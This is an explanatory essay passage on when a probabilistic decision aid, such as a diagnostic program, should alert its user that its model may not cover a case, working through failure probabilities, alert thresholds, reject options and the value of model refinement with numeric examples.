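# When to Alert a User That a Probabilistic Model May Not Apply

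## What it means for a model not to cover a case

A probabilistic decision aid is a program that takes its user's observations and calculates the probability of each possible explanation. A diagnostic aid, for example, takes a patient's symptoms and test results and gives the doctor a probability for every disease in its model. If the patient has a disease that the model leaves out, the program still divides all of the probability among the diseases it contains, and may rate one of them as almost certain. *Conflict and Surprise* (Kathryn Laskey, 1991) gives this example and two others: a threat-assessment system that mistakes electronic interference on a radar screen for real targets, and a navigation system whose sensors go wrong in unforeseen weather.

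One remedy is an alert, a message telling the user that the model may not apply to the case. An alert can prevent a bad decision, but it also takes up the user's time and may discourage her from following sound advice, so it is worth sending only in some cases.

A toy version of the diagnostic aid shows how a wrong answer can get such a high probability. Suppose the model contains three diseases, A, B and C, and that half the patients have A, 30% have B and 20% have C. A patient has a set of findings that occurs in 38 out of 10,000 patients with A, and in 2 out of 10,000 patients with each of B and C. Under the model, the findings have a total probability of 0.5 × 0.0038 + 0.3 × 0.0002 + 0.2 × 0.0002 = 0.002, and A contributes 0.0019 of it. The aid therefore reports A with probability 0.95, even though A rarely produces these findings. The 0.95 comes from comparing A with B and C, and does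 not reflect how badly all three fit.

The low total does not prove that there is a problem either, because with many findings every particular combination is improbable, as Laskey notes. *Analysis in HUGIN of Data Conflict* (Jensen, Chamberlain and colleagues, 1990), a paper on software for probabilistic networks, notes that updating the probabilities reveals a problem only when the findings are outright inconsistent, which is rare. Otherwise, the program prints its percentages as usual.

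### Small worlds and larger worlds

Laskey takes the term *small world* from the statistician Leonard Savage and uses it for the restricted set of possibilities that the model represents, here three diseases and a list of findings. The *larger world* also includes what the model leaves out: further values of its existing variables, such as a fourth value, D, for "disease", and variables it lacks, such as whether the patient has recently been abroad.

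The *assessed model*, $P^a$, is the distribution the aid computes with. Whoever supplied its numbers had some context in mind, and Laskey represents that context as a single proposition, $q$. For the diagnostic aid, $q$ states that the patient has A, B or C and that the omitted variables are in their usual state. $q$ can also include assumptions about how variables relate to each other. If two symptoms are independent given the disease except in patients who take a certain drug, then "does not take the drug" is part of $q$. Thus $P^a(x) = P(x \mid q)$, and "A with probability 0.95" is short for "A with probability 0.95, if $q$ is true". An *uncovered case* is one in which $q$ is false.

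Jensen and colleagues describe a system that monitors pregnancy by blood analysis, using a model that includes only diseases relevant to pregnant women. If the blood comes from a man, the model does not cover the case. They also treat flawed test results as cases the model does not cover, since the model cannot distinguish a bad measurement from an uncovered patient. So $q$ should include the assumption that the laboratory tested the blood correctly.

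In a discussion printed in *The Foundations of Statistical Inference* (1962), Savage considered the melting point of californium, which might sublimate without melting or behave like glass. Bayes's theorem will still give a distribution for the melting point, but that distribution assumes there is one, and the calculation leaves out the probability that there is none. This condition is easy to forget. Later in the same discussion, E. S. Pearson suggested starting out knowing that the probabilities are conditional and then forgetting it on reaching the answer.

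Some exceptions lie within $q$. A model that gives a symptom a probability of 0.9 in disease A already allows for the one in ten patients with the disease who don't have the symptom. Laskey (1990), in *A Probabilistic Reasoning Environment*, describes the remaining 0.1 as a single number that summarizes all the exceptions nobody thought worth spelling out. That summary is fair until one of those exceptions has occurred and matters to the conclusion. Laskey sorts exceptions by how hard they are for the system to find: those it lists explicitly, those it considered while building its argument and can easily regenerate, those it would find only after further search, and those missing from its knowledge base. Disease D is in the last group, so the aid can't find it by searching its own files.

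### How the evidence changes the failure probability

Let the *failure probability* $\varepsilon$ be the probability, before any evidence is in, that the case is uncovered. Laskey assumes that it is small, since otherwise nobody would have built the aid on $q$. Let $P^{\circ}$ be the distribution that holds when $q$ is false. The larger-world distribution is then a weighted average of the two:

$$P(x) = (1-\varepsilon)\,P^a(x) + \varepsilon\,P^{\circ}(x).$$

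With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the assessed model's probability for any event is off by at most one percentage point. That is a very good approximation before anyone examines the patient, but the bound does not apply to probabilities conditioned on what the examination finds.

Suppose the evidence is $e$. The probability that a case is uncovered and shows $e$ is $\varepsilon P^{\circ}(e)$, and the probability that it is covered and shows $e$ is $(1-\varepsilon)P^a(e)$. Dividing the first by the sum of both gives the failure probability after the evidence,

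$$\varepsilon^* = \frac{\varepsilon P^{\circ}(e)}{(1-\varepsilon)P^a(e) + \varepsilon P^{\circ}(e)},$$

and dividing the first by the second gives the same thing as odds:

$$\frac{\varepsilon^*}{1-\varepsilon^*} = \frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon} \times \frac{P^{\circ}(e)}{P^a(e)}.$$

The last factor is a likelihood ratio, which measures how much more often the evidence occurs in uncovered cases than the assessed model predicts.

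With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the prior odds that the model does not cover the patient are 1 to 99. If the findings are twice as probable in uncovered patients as under the model, the odds become 2 to 99 and $\varepsilon^*$ is 0.020. If they are 16 times as probable, the odds become 16 to 99 and $\varepsilon^*$ is 0.139. If they are 99 times as probable, the odds are even and $\varepsilon^*$ is 0.5.

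In the toy example the findings had probability 0.002 under the model, so a ratio of 16 means that they turn up in 3.2% of uncovered patients, which is hardly a lot. What should the doctor now believe about disease A? The larger-world answer has the same form as before, with $\varepsilon^*$ in place of $\varepsilon$:

$$P(A \mid e) = (1-\varepsilon^*)\,P^a(A \mid e) + \varepsilon^* P^{\circ}(A \mid e).$$

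If uncovered patients never have A, the second term vanishes and the 0.95 on the screen shrinks to 0.861 × 0.95 = 0.82. The chance that the diagnosis is wrong has gone from 5% to 18%. (At a ratio of 2 the answer would have been 0.93, and few doctors would act differently on that.)

The average of $\varepsilon^*$ over all patients is still $\varepsilon$, so an audit could correctly find that the aid's assumptions hold for 99 patients in 100, even though they fail for one in seven of those who look like this one. Laskey explains that this gap arises because conditioning is nonlinear, so an error that is negligible in the joint distribution may not stay negligible after division by the small probability of the evidence.

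The formula also gives less encouraging results in two cases. If the findings are impossible under the assessed model, $\varepsilon^*$ is 1 and the program's arithmetic breaks down, though this failure is easy to notice. If D mimics A so closely that the findings are equally probable either way, the ratio is 1 and $\varepsilon^*$ stays at 0.01. The findings then can't identify that patient as one the model doesn't cover, so no alert based on them will help.

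### The distribution nobody has

All of this assumes a value for $P^{\circ}(e)$. Savage and the statistician George Barnard had argued over that quantity in *The Foundations of Statistical Inference*. Barnard held that nobody can list all the hypotheses that might explain a set of data. Savage replied that one can always complete the list by adding a catch-all "something else", usually with a very small probability, though he granted that the probability of any datum under "something else" would be particularly vague. Barnard said "we do not know" the probability that a penny comes up heads given "something else".

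Dennis Lindley was willing to give the unlisted hypotheses a probability of $\varepsilon$ and to state his conclusions on the condition that one of the listed hypotheses, with total probability $1-\varepsilon$, was true. Barnard pointed out that $\varepsilon$ might be anything up to 1. When Lindley said that he would bet at 2 to 1 on a conditional probability of a third, Barnard answered that he could do so only if he knew the condition was true. I. J. Good proposed a conditional bet, which is called off if the condition fails. That seems a reasonable solution for a scientist reporting a result, but it doesn't help a doctor, because the treatment goes ahead whether the patient has A or D. Barnard's objection therefore still applies to decision aids.

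One could try to include "something else" in the model anyway. The builders of MUNIN, a large diagnostic network for muscle and nerve disorders, added "other" states and "other" variables. Jensen and colleagues report that this was claimed to be fairly successful, but that it raised several difficulties. The builders did not know what "other" stood for, so they could not specify its conditional probabilities. They instead fed the network conflicting data and adjusted the tables until "other" became probable when it should. Each "other" state also responded only to its own part of the network, whereas conflict is a property of the findings as a whole. Connecting these states meant extending the network drastically, and the computation could also grow dramatically.

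Laskey adds that asking for $P^{\circ}(e)$ is somewhat circular. The modeller settled on $P^a$ to avoid the work of modelling the many improbable situations in which it fails, and anyone who can supply $P^{\circ}(e)$ has already done that work. Researchers have therefore looked for warning signs that don't require $P^{\circ}(e)$. J. D. F. Habbema proposed one for medical diagnosis in 1976, and Jensen and colleagues proposed another in 1990. Laskey's 1991 paper supplied a general framework that uses a deliberately simple rival model in place of $P^{\circ}$.

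The larger-world distribution $P$ also needs interpreting. In *Conflict and Surprise*, Laskey imagines an expert who gave the numbers for $P^a$ while thinking only about the small world. $P$ is the distribution the same expert would reach by making the effort to assess the larger world, and the expert would be more satisfied with a system built on $P$. Laskey does not claim that the expert already has well-defined probabilities over the larger world.

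*The Bounded Bayesian* (1992), her next paper on the subject, concerns an automated reasoner and claims even less. There $P$ is a model that the reasoner would prefer to its small-world model if it could compute $P$, and she says she does not assume the reasoner has beliefs about the "grand world". She is concerned that the formal case for decision theory presupposes coherence over the grand world, which leaves it unclear what justifies using the theory on a small part of it. She therefore treats the small-world models as approximations and studies how good they are.

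She does this for a forecaster that can hold only two models at a time, a current one and a challenger, and keeps whichever has the higher posterior probability given all the data so far. If the set of models is finite and each one comes up as challenger infinitely often, the forecasts converge in probability to those of the full mixture of models, even though the forecaster never computes that mixture. This result assumes that the mixture is itself adequate. A forecaster loses this guarantee if it forgets old data and judges each challenger over a trial period of fixed length. Longer trials help, but they also keep a bad first model in use for longer.

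These results are somewhat reassuring for a forecaster who has a long run of cases and gets feedback on each, but they don't help a patient who is waiting to be seen now. Laskey notes that real forecasters cannot wait until infinity, and for the short run she refers back to the 1991 diagnostics.

Binmore (2017) raises a more basic doubt in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*. He recalls that Savage called it "preposterous" and "utterly ridiculous" to apply his own theory outside a small world. On Binmore's reading, Savage meant a setting in which the decision-maker can examine in advance everything she might learn and adjust her opinions until they are consistent, which is a stricter condition than a restricted list of possibilities. Nobody has done that for a world with unlisted diseases. When something happens that she had not thought through, she would be foolish not to think again,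 and her new opinions need not match those Bayes's rule would have given her. That seems right about what a doctor should believe after a fresh look at an odd patient. It is a weaker objection to using the odds formula to judge whether a fresh look is worth having, which is all an alert needs to address.

### Four kinds of case

Most patients on whom doctors use the aid have A, B or C, with typical symptoms. The model covers these patients, so an alert would waste the doctor's time or lead her to abandon a correct diagnosis.

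A model can cover a patient whose findings look strange. Suppose a fuller version of the aid also contains a disease that strikes one person in 100,000, with symptoms that hardly any other disease produces. Those symptoms are very improbable under $P^a$, but the model includes the disease with the right probabilities, so updating on the symptoms raises the disease's probability as it should. Jensen and colleagues warn that typical findings from a very rare case can look like conflicting data. An alert on such a patient is a *false alert*, because the model covers the case.

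Suppose a patient has D, and the model does not cover this patient. If A and D call for the same antibiotic, the aid's diagnosis is wrong but the prescription is right. An alert would be correct, but a doctor who acted on it would gain nothing and might switch to a worse treatment. Such cases are common. Laskey remarks that we almost never believe that our probability models represent the truth. On a strict reading of $q$, then, nearly every patient is uncovered in some small respect, and for nearly all of them the discrepancy makes no difference to what the doctor should do.

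An alert is valuable only when the patient has D, the treatment for A would be useless or dangerous, and the warning would lead the doctor to choose better. The failure probability does not separate these cases from the rest, because it includes both harmless and harmful failures. If three out of four uncovered patients with these findings would get the right treatment anyway, an $\varepsilon^*$ of 0.139 means there is about a 3.5% chance that a warning could help this patient.

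## The basic rule for when to alert

Whether a 3.5% chance of helping a patient justifies interrupting the doctor depends on how much the warning could help and how much harm the interruption could do. Laskey calls her 1991 heuristics "decision theoretically motivated" but does not write out this comparison. The rule below does so using her failure probability, $\varepsilon^*$, but the formula and its other quantities are not hers.

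Suppose the doctor follows the aid's advice unless an alert changes her mind. The *interruption cost*, $c$, is the time and attention an alert takes up, whether or not it is right. The *heeding probability*, $h$, is the probability that she changes course after an alert, for example by choosing a different drug. If the model does not cover the patient, changing course prevents the *avoidable loss*, $L$. If the model does cover the patient, the loss from setting aside its sound advice is the *cost of needless doubt*, $D$.

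An alert therefore saves $L$ with probability $h\varepsilon^*$, loses $D$ with probability $h(1-\varepsilon^*)$, and costs $c$ every time. Its net value, compared with silence, is

$$V = h\,[\varepsilon^* L - (1-\varepsilon^*)D] - c.$$

The alert is worth sending if $V$ is positive. Dividing by $h$ and collecting the terms in $\varepsilon^*$ gives $\varepsilon^*(L+D) > c/h + D$, so the aid should alert when

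$$\varepsilon^* > \frac{c/h + D}{L + D}.$$

The term $c/h$ is the burden of interruption per changed decision. If the doctor heeds half of her alerts, she is interrupted twice, on average, for each decision she changes.

$L$ is the average loss over all uncovered patients with the same findings, including those who would come to no harm. If three in four of them would get the right treatment anyway and the fourth stands to lose 400, then $L$ is 100. Multiplying 0.139 by 100 gives 13.9, as does multiplying the 3.5% chance of a harmful failure by 400. Multiplying 3.5% by 100 would be wrong because it discounts for the harmless failures twice.

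### The rule applied to the diagnostic aid

If one interruption counts as a loss of 1, and $L = 100$, $D = 2$ and $h = 0.5$, the threshold is (1/0.5 + 2)/(100 + 2) = 4/102, or about 0.039.

For the patient whose $\varepsilon^*$ was 0.139, the net value of an alert is 0.5 × (13.9 − 1.7) − 1, or about +5.1. For the patient whose $\varepsilon^*$ was 0.020, the possible gain and loss almost cancel, so the net value is about −1.0. The aid should alert the doctor only about the first patient.

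These values of $L$, $c$ and $h$ are invented, and real ones take some work to find, so the table shows how much each one matters. Each row changes one quantity and keeps the others as above.

| Change | Threshold for $\varepsilon^*$ | Net value of an alert at $\varepsilon^* = 0.139$ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.039 | +5.1 |
| $L = 10$ | 0.333 | −1.2 |
| $L = 1000$ | 0.004 | about +68 |
| $D = 0$ | 0.020 | +6.0 |
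| $D = 20$ | 0.183 | −2.7 |
| $h = 0.1$ | 0.118 | +0.2 |
| $h = 1$ | 0.029 | +11.2 |
| $c = 0.1$ | 0.022 | +6.0 |
| $c = 5$ | 0.118 | +1.1 |

The avoidable loss $L$ affects the threshold most. With $L = 1000$, the threshold falls below 0.01, which is the probability of failure before anyone has examined the patient. An alert would then be worthwhile even for a patient about whom the aid has no findings, and the hospital should probably ask whether to use the aid at all.

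Reducing $c$ can lower the threshold only to $D/(L+D)$, or 0.0196, because any alert can lead the doctor to abandon a correct diagnosis. If $hL$ is no larger than $c$, no failure probability justifies an alert. In the example, this happens when she heeds at most one alert in a hundred.

The formula assumes that the doctor is equally likely to heed a correct alert and a false one, but she may do better because she can see the patient. If she heeds alerts with probability $h_1$ on uncovered patients and $h_0$ on covered ones, the threshold becomes $(c + h_0 D)/(h_1 L + h_0 D)$. With $h_1 = 0.8$ and $h_0 = 0.2$, it falls to 0.017. With the values swapped, it rises to 0.120, so a doctor who heeds false alerts more often than correct ones should get far fewer alerts.

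The formula also assumes the interruption cost is a fixed amount added to the other costs. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) considers one person who helps with several tasks, where a question about one task uses up capacity to help with the others. A doctor with a full ward is in a similar position, and her fifth alert of the hour may well have a higher interruption cost than her first. One can keep the formula by using a higher $c$ at busy times.

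### When no answer would change the treatment

Suppose A and D call for the same antibiotic, and the doctor would prescribe it whatever she found out after an alert. Then $h$ is zero and the net value is $-c$, however large $\varepsilon^*$ is.

The same result holds for information in general. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), a paper on AI agents that stop to ask their users questions, traces the theory to work by Lindley in 1956 and Howard in 1966. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies it to agents built on language models. To calculate the value of a question, the agent estimates the expected utility of the best action it could take after each possible answer, averages these estimates over the answers, and subtracts the expected utility of acting now. The agent asks only if that value exceeds the burden on the user.

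If the same action is best after every answer, its expected utility averaged over the answers equals its expected utility now. Asking therefore has no benefit to offset the burden it imposes.

Dong and colleagues compared this rule with simpler ones on four tasks. Under one alternative, the agent kept asking questions until the model's stated confidence passed a fixed level. Across different penalties for communication, the value-of-information rule matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. This is fair evidence for weighing the stakes of each decision rather than relying on a confidence level. It is weak evidence about cases the model doesn't cover, though, because in the medical task the agent chose from a known set of 15 diseases.

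*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) uses the same test, in which the agent asks the user a question if the value of asking, minus the burden of asking, is higher than the value of acting at once. One version of its question-answering benchmark lets the user correct a wrong answer, and another treats the agent's answer as final. The chance of correction matters for alerts too. If the doctor will see the patient tomorrow and can still change the drug, an early mistake does less harm, so $L$ is smaller and the threshold is higher.

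### Between silence and interruption

So far the aid has had only two options. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, a program with three. LookOut scanned a user's email and offered to schedule meetings. It estimated the probability that the user wanted this help, then did nothing, asked her, or opened the calendar without asking.

Each option has one utility if the user wants help and another if she doesn't, so its expected utility is a straight line when plotted against the probability that she wants help. The best option at any probability is the one with the highest line, and the thresholds are the probabilities at which the best option changes. If the only options are to act or not act, there is a single threshold, $p^*$. If we replace "the user wants help" with "the model does not cover the patient", and "act" with "alert", $p^*$ becomes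 the alert threshold derived above.

Asking is usually less useful than acting if the user wants help, and less annoying if she doesn't. Adding the option to ask can therefore replace $p^*$ with two thresholds. The system then does nothing below the lower threshold, asks between the two, and acts above the higher one.

The diagnostic aid could ask whether the patient has recently been abroad. Suppose the answer is yes for 80% of uncovered patients with these findings and 10% of covered ones, and that having to answer is a loss of 0.3 to the doctor. For the patient whose $\varepsilon^*$ is 0.020, an alert is not worth sending. A "yes" would multiply the odds of failure by 8, from 2:99 to 16:99, which raises $\varepsilon^*$ to 0.139 and makes an alert worth 5.1. The chance of a "yes" is about 11%, so the question is worth 0.58, or 0.28 after subtracting the doctor's loss.

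For the patient whose $\varepsilon^*$ is already 0.139, the same question is worth only 0.19. It can help only if a "no" cancels the alert, and a "no" would lower $\varepsilon^*$ to 0.035, barely below the threshold. The aid should alert the doctor about this patient without asking.

With these figures, silence is best below 0.013, asking the question is best from 0.013 to 0.129, and an immediate alert is best above 0.129. The option to ask raises the threshold for an immediate alert from 0.039 to 0.129, because the alert now has to be better than both silence and asking.

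The aid could also hand the case over to a specialist. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021), a survey of systems that can decline to answer, describes deferring to a human expert as a way to handle uncertain predictions. If a specialist costs 10 and always reconsiders the diagnosis ($h = 1$), handing the case over is better than an alert when $\varepsilon^*$ is above 0.196.

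Some options need no interruption. When LookOut could not work out the day of a meeting, it showed the user the relevant week and left the rest to her. Horvitz describes this as "doing less" but doing it correctly. Similarly, the diagnostic aid could report "bacterial infection" where it would normally report "disease A", or recommend a drug that works against several infections. Such a cautious default takes almost none of the doctor's attention, but patients who do have A get vaguer advice or a less suitable drug.

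LookOut could also put a red check mark on its icon instead of stepping in, and the user could hover over the icon to see what it proposed. A medical system could similarly leave a note in the patient's record. The doctor may not read the note in time to help this patient, but the people who maintain the model can collect such notes to find out what the model lacks.

An aid that stays silent now can also alert the user later. *Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) surveys programs that offer help without a request, and it gives staying silent a value of its own because the program can keep observing and step in later. If a test result is due in an hour and treatment won't start before then, the aid can reasonably wait for the result.

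Horvitz lets designers or users choose the thresholds directly instead of calculating them, but he points out that their choice implies a set of utilities. For instance, if $D$ and $c/h$ are both 2, a hospital that alerts doctors only when the failure probability is above 0.2 is acting as though the avoidable loss were 18. If its doctors think a missed case of D is much worse than that, the threshold is too high.

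### Chow's reject option

Pattern recognition research has its own rule for withholding an answer, called the *reject option*. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) traces it to C. K. Chow in 1957, and the usual reference is his later paper, *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). In *Reject Options and Confidence Measures for kNN Classifiers*, Dalitz (2009) explains that the classifier gives no answer if its highest posterior probability is below $1-t$, and that the best value of $t$ is the loss from a rejection divided by the loss from an error.

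*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives a two-class example in which the penalty for rejecting is 0.2. The classifier answers "positive" whenever the probability of that class is above 0.8, whether it is 0.88 or 0.96.

This rule works well for a patient with a 50% chance each of A and B, but it does not help when the aid is confident and wrong. Suppose handing a patient over is a tenth as bad as a misdiagnosis, so the aid answers whenever its highest probability is above 0.9. It would then answer for the patient with A at 0.95. But when $\varepsilon^*$ is 0.139, the larger-world probability of A is only 0.82, and the aid would hand the patient over if it applied Chow's rule to that number. The fault is therefore in the posterior that the aid uses, not in the rule.

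Dalitz notes that Chow assumed all the classes and their probabilities are known, so the only reason to reject a case is ambiguity between classes. Hendrickx and colleagues call this *ambiguity rejection* and distinguish it from *novelty rejection*, in which a system declines to answer because the case is too unlike its training examples.

*Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues, 2023) shows that a fixed confidence threshold can give arbitrarily bad decisions when a single class is missing from the model. In one of its examples, the known classes are all equally probable. For the diagnostic aid, A, B and C might each have a true probability of 0.3 for one patient, with 0.1 for D, which the aid leaves out. For another patient, A, B and C might each have 0.03, with 0.91 for D. The aid reports one third for each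 known disease in both cases, so no threshold on its output can separate the two patients.

The rule needs a further term for the chance that the case is uncovered. Franc, Prusa and Paplham (2023), in *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection*, derive the best rule for the ideal case in which both distributions are known. In the notation used here, the system should reject when

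$$r + \frac{\varepsilon^*}{1-\varepsilon^*}\,G > R,$$

where $r$ is the expected loss from answering if the model applies, $G$ is the loss that rejecting avoids on an uncovered case, and $R$ is the loss from rejecting a covered one. If no case is ever uncovered, the middle term vanishes and Chow's rule remains. If the doctor heeds every alert, the alert rule has the same form, with $G = L - c$ and $R - r = D + c$.

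Franc and colleagues also tested the idea on synthetic data, requiring each method to accept at least 70% of covered cases and at most 20% of uncovered ones. A method that combined a score for ordinary errors with a score for uncovered cases had an error rate of 13.3% on the covered cases it accepted. Two methods that used a single score had error rates of 14.3% and 15.7%, and a third could not meet the requirement. The improvement is modest, and a real aid would first have to estimate both scores.

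Estimation errors can be a problem for Chow's rule even when no class is missing. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* finds that the rule no longer gives the best balance of errors and rejections when the posteriors are inaccurate, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. Separate thresholds may well help with A, B and C, but D would still have no threshold.

A system's own confidence can be a poor guide to whether it is right. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) examined 5,537 questions that a small language model, Mistral-7B, had answered with at least 95% confidence. Only 74.6% of the answers were correct, and discarding the least certain fifth raised this only to 77.7%. The paper attributes the overconfidence to training that pushes the model's confidence close to 100% for right and wrong answers alike, so these errors need not be uncovered cases in Laskey's sense. But they show that abstaining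 when confidence is low can leave most of the confident errors in place.

### Whether users are owed an alert

One might object to weighing the consequences of a warning at all. The doctor is responsible for her patient, and the aid's 0.95 rests on assumptions she did not choose. On this view, if the aid has calculated a 2% chance that those assumptions are false, its designers should not decide for her that she is better off not knowing. The hospital owes her a warning whatever the consequences, and the term $D$ wrongly treats honest information as a harm. Laskey comes fairly close to this view in her abstract, where she states flatly that users "need to be alerted" to cases the model does not cover, though she doesn't argue that anyone has a duty to alert them.

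The objection is a good argument for *standing disclosure*, which means telling every user what the model includes, what it assumes and how often it fails, in a place they can always check. The aid could show "considers only A, B and C" next to each diagnosis, with almost no added burden per patient. Interrupting the doctor about a particular patient takes her attention away from something else, which may be another patient, so a hospital's duty to disclose these limits does not by itself create a duty to interrupt her.

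A duty to interrupt would also be hard to state. The aid usually can't determine whether the model covers a patient, and has at best an estimate of $\varepsilon^*$, which is almost never zero. If the aid had to interrupt at every nonzero value, it would do so for almost every patient, and the doctor would learn no more than she would from a permanent notice. If it had to interrupt only above some threshold, somebody would have to choose the threshold, and it is hard to see how to do that without considering the consequences.

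In Tang and colleagues' framework, a program may take only those actions that the user has authorized, and no expected benefit makes up for missing permission. Standing disclosure could be a similar duty, one that every aid must meet before anyone weighs the value of individual alerts. The doctor could also set the alert threshold herself, as LookOut's users could, which would answer the complaint that designers are deciding for her.

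The objection is harder to answer when the failure is certain. Suppose a laboratory confirms that the patient has D while the aid still shows A at 0.95. With $\varepsilon^*$ equal to 1, an alert in the running example is worth 0.5 × 100 − 1 = 49, so the calculation supports the alert that duty requires. But if A and D have the same treatment, $L$ may be zero, and under the rule the aid would then stay silent about a diagnosis known to be wrong. Patients can have good reasons to want the right diagnosis even if their treatment stays the same, for example because D runs in families. One could include those reasons in $L$. Even if nobody does, the aid should at least correct the diagnosis on the screen, which it can do without interrupting anyone.

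## Estimating the chance of failure and the loss at stake

The alert rule needs values for $\varepsilon^*$ and $L$, and both depend on possibilities the model leaves out. Laskey points out in *Conflict and Surprise* that an exact calculation of whether to revise a model would require revising it first, which is "clearly infeasible". For the diagnostic aid, someone would have to add D and every other missing disease, recalculate the probabilities, and compare the new advice with the old.

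Laskey uses a straw model, a deliberately simple rival, in place of the missing model. Decision analysts already had another method, which is to assign a probability to each result a better model might give and use these estimates to decide whether the modelling is worth doing.

### Modelling as a source of information

*The Use and Value of Models in Decision Analysis* (Nickerson and Boyd, 1980) treats a model as a source of information, much like a medical test. A doctor can judge whether to order a test without knowing its result if she has some idea how likely each result is and what she would do about it. The expected value of modelling is the amount by which using the model's results increases the expected value of the outcome.

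They find that, under certain conditions, improving the model is most valuable when the options have equal expected values beforehand. If one option is far ahead, a better model will probably recommend it too, so improving the model wouldn't change the decision.

The same pattern holds for the diagnostic aid. Suppose an investigation could establish for certain whether the model covers a patient. With the running figures ($L = 100$, $D = 2$, $h = 0.5$, $c = 1$), an alert gains 49 on average if the patient is uncovered and loses 2 if the patient is covered. When $\varepsilon^*$ is 0.020, the aid would otherwise send no alert, so the investigation gains 49 for the 2% of patients who are uncovered, or 0.97 per patient on average. When $\varepsilon^*$ is 0.139, the aid would otherwise send an alert, so the investigation saves 2 for the 86% who are covered, or 1.72 per patient. The investigation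 is worth most when $\varepsilon^*$ is at the threshold of 0.039, where sending an alert and not sending one are equally good. Its value there is 1.92 per patient, which is less than the loss from two interruptions.

*A Perspective on Confidence and Its Use in Focusing Attention* (Heckerman and Jimison, 1987) applies this reasoning to a bet on a football game. The bettor wins $5,000 if his team wins and pays $5,000 if it loses. He hesitates to give a probability because it depends on whether a star player is suspended, whether the field is wet, and whether the players get a bonus. So he gives a probability of winning for each of the eight combinations, ranging from 0.4 to 0.7, and averages them, weighting each by how likely its combination is. The result is 0.53, which gives the bet an expected value of $300.

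Thinking the bet through may also lead him to wait. If he can delay the decision until just before the game, he will know all three facts and can refuse the bet in the one combination where his team is likely to lose. That combination has a probability of about 0.14, and betting in that case would lose him $1,000 on average, so the option to wait is worth about $140.

Heckerman and Jimison also consider whether an analysis like this is worth doing. They suppose that he has an hour to decide and that an hour of analysis costs him $50. Before starting, he guesses that the analysis has a 25% chance of putting his probability below 0.5 and a 25% chance of putting it above 0.6. They fit a curve to those two guesses, and a simulation gives a value of about $150 for the analysis, so he should do it. Recalculating from the same two guesses gives about $110. If the curve is centred on 0.53 instead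 of 0.55, the value is about $170. The analysis is worth doing in each case because there is a fair chance that it would show the bet to be a bad one.

The method is quick because its inputs are rough. Heckerman and Jimison note that specifying a precise curve would probably take longer than doing the full analysis. They leave open whether people's rough guesses are accurate, or whether someone would give the same guesses twice, and they propose experiments to find out. The football bet is a hypothetical example, so it shows how the calculation works but not how well people can supply its inputs.

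### The expected value of refinement

Poh and Horvitz (1993), in *Reasoning about the Value of Decision-Model Refinement*, give a general formula. Let $\mu_k$ be the expected utility that a refined model would assign to action $k$. Nobody knows $\mu_k$ before doing the refinement, but an analyst can give a probability distribution for it. The expected value of refinement is

$$\mathrm{EVR} = E[\max_k \mu_k] - \max_k E[\mu_k].$$

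This calculation is the same as the one for the value of asking a user a question, except that the refined model replaces the user's answer. The net value is the result minus the effort of refining the model.

In their example, a host can hold a party outdoors or indoors. An outdoor party has utility 1 in sunshine and 0 in rain, and an indoor party has utility 0.57 in sunshine and 0.67 in rain. If the probability of rain is $\pi$, the expected utilities are $1 - \pi$ outdoors and $0.57 + 0.1\pi$ indoors. The two are equal when $\pi$ is 0.391.

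The host thinks that a more careful forecast would put $\pi$ somewhere between 0.3 and 0.5, with every value equally likely. The average is 0.4, so without further work he should hold the party indoors, for an expected utility of 0.61. He would change his mind if the forecast put $\pi$ below 0.391, and the probability of that is 0.455. His gain would range from 0.10 (at $\pi = 0.3$) to zero (at $\pi = 0.391$), with an average of 0.05. The value of the forecast is therefore 0.455 × 0.05, or 0.0227. Poh and Horvitz get 0.0224 because they round the switching point to 0.38.

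They also consider other refinements of the same decision. The values below are recalculated from their distributions.

| Refinement | Best expected utility without it | Value of refinement |
|---|---|---|
| Better estimate of the probability of rain | 0.61 | 0.0227 |
| Better estimate of how much the host likes an indoor party | 0.61 | 0.0044 |
| Splitting "rain" into "drizzle" and "downpour" | 0.62 | 0.0008 |
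| Adding the porch as a third location | 0.62 | 0.0011 |

The paper gives larger values for the last three, but these do not follow from its stated distributions. For example, when the host splits "rain" in two, neither option can have an expected utility above 0.63. He can already expect 0.62 without the split, so the gain can't exceed 0.01.

Medical researchers still use the formula. *Value of Information Analysis for External Validation of Risk Prediction Models* (2022) applies it to the choice between using a risk model, treating every patient and treating none. It scores each strategy by net benefit, which credits correct treatment and penalizes unnecessary treatment. In its case study, knowing the true net benefits would raise net benefit by only 0.0005 on average, because the validation data had already made the best strategy fairly clear.

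With the diagnostic aid, a hospital can use the formula to decide whether to study a group of patients more closely. Suppose a search of old records has a 0.7 probability of showing that $\varepsilon^*$ for certain findings is 0.01 and a 0.3 probability of showing that it is 0.10. The average is 0.037, just below the threshold, so without the search the aid should not send an alert. If the search showed 0.10, an alert would be worth 3.1, so the search is worth 0.3 × 3.1 = 0.93 for each future patient with these findings. If the search were as burdensome as 200 interruptions, its benefit would make up for that burden after about 215 patients. If the possible values were 0.08 and 0.20 instead, the search would be worth nothing for this decision, because the aid should send alerts in either case.

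The analyst still needs a way to estimate these distributions. Poh and Horvitz suspect that experienced analysts have stable opinions about how much a given kind of refinement tends to change a model, and they suggest that automated systems could collect statistics on these changes. Both ideas are plausible, but the paper doesn't test them.

### Estimating the failure probability

One way to estimate $\varepsilon$ is to ask an expert. "How often do the aid's assumptions fail?" is hard to answer directly, so it helps to consider each kind of failure separately, as the football bettor did. A doctor might say that 0.6% of patients have a disease outside the model, that the laboratory makes a serious mistake for 0.3%, and that 0.1% take a drug that changes the symptoms. If these problems rarely occur together, $\varepsilon$ is about their sum, 0.01. This estimate is probably too low, because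 it leaves out any failures the doctor did not think of.

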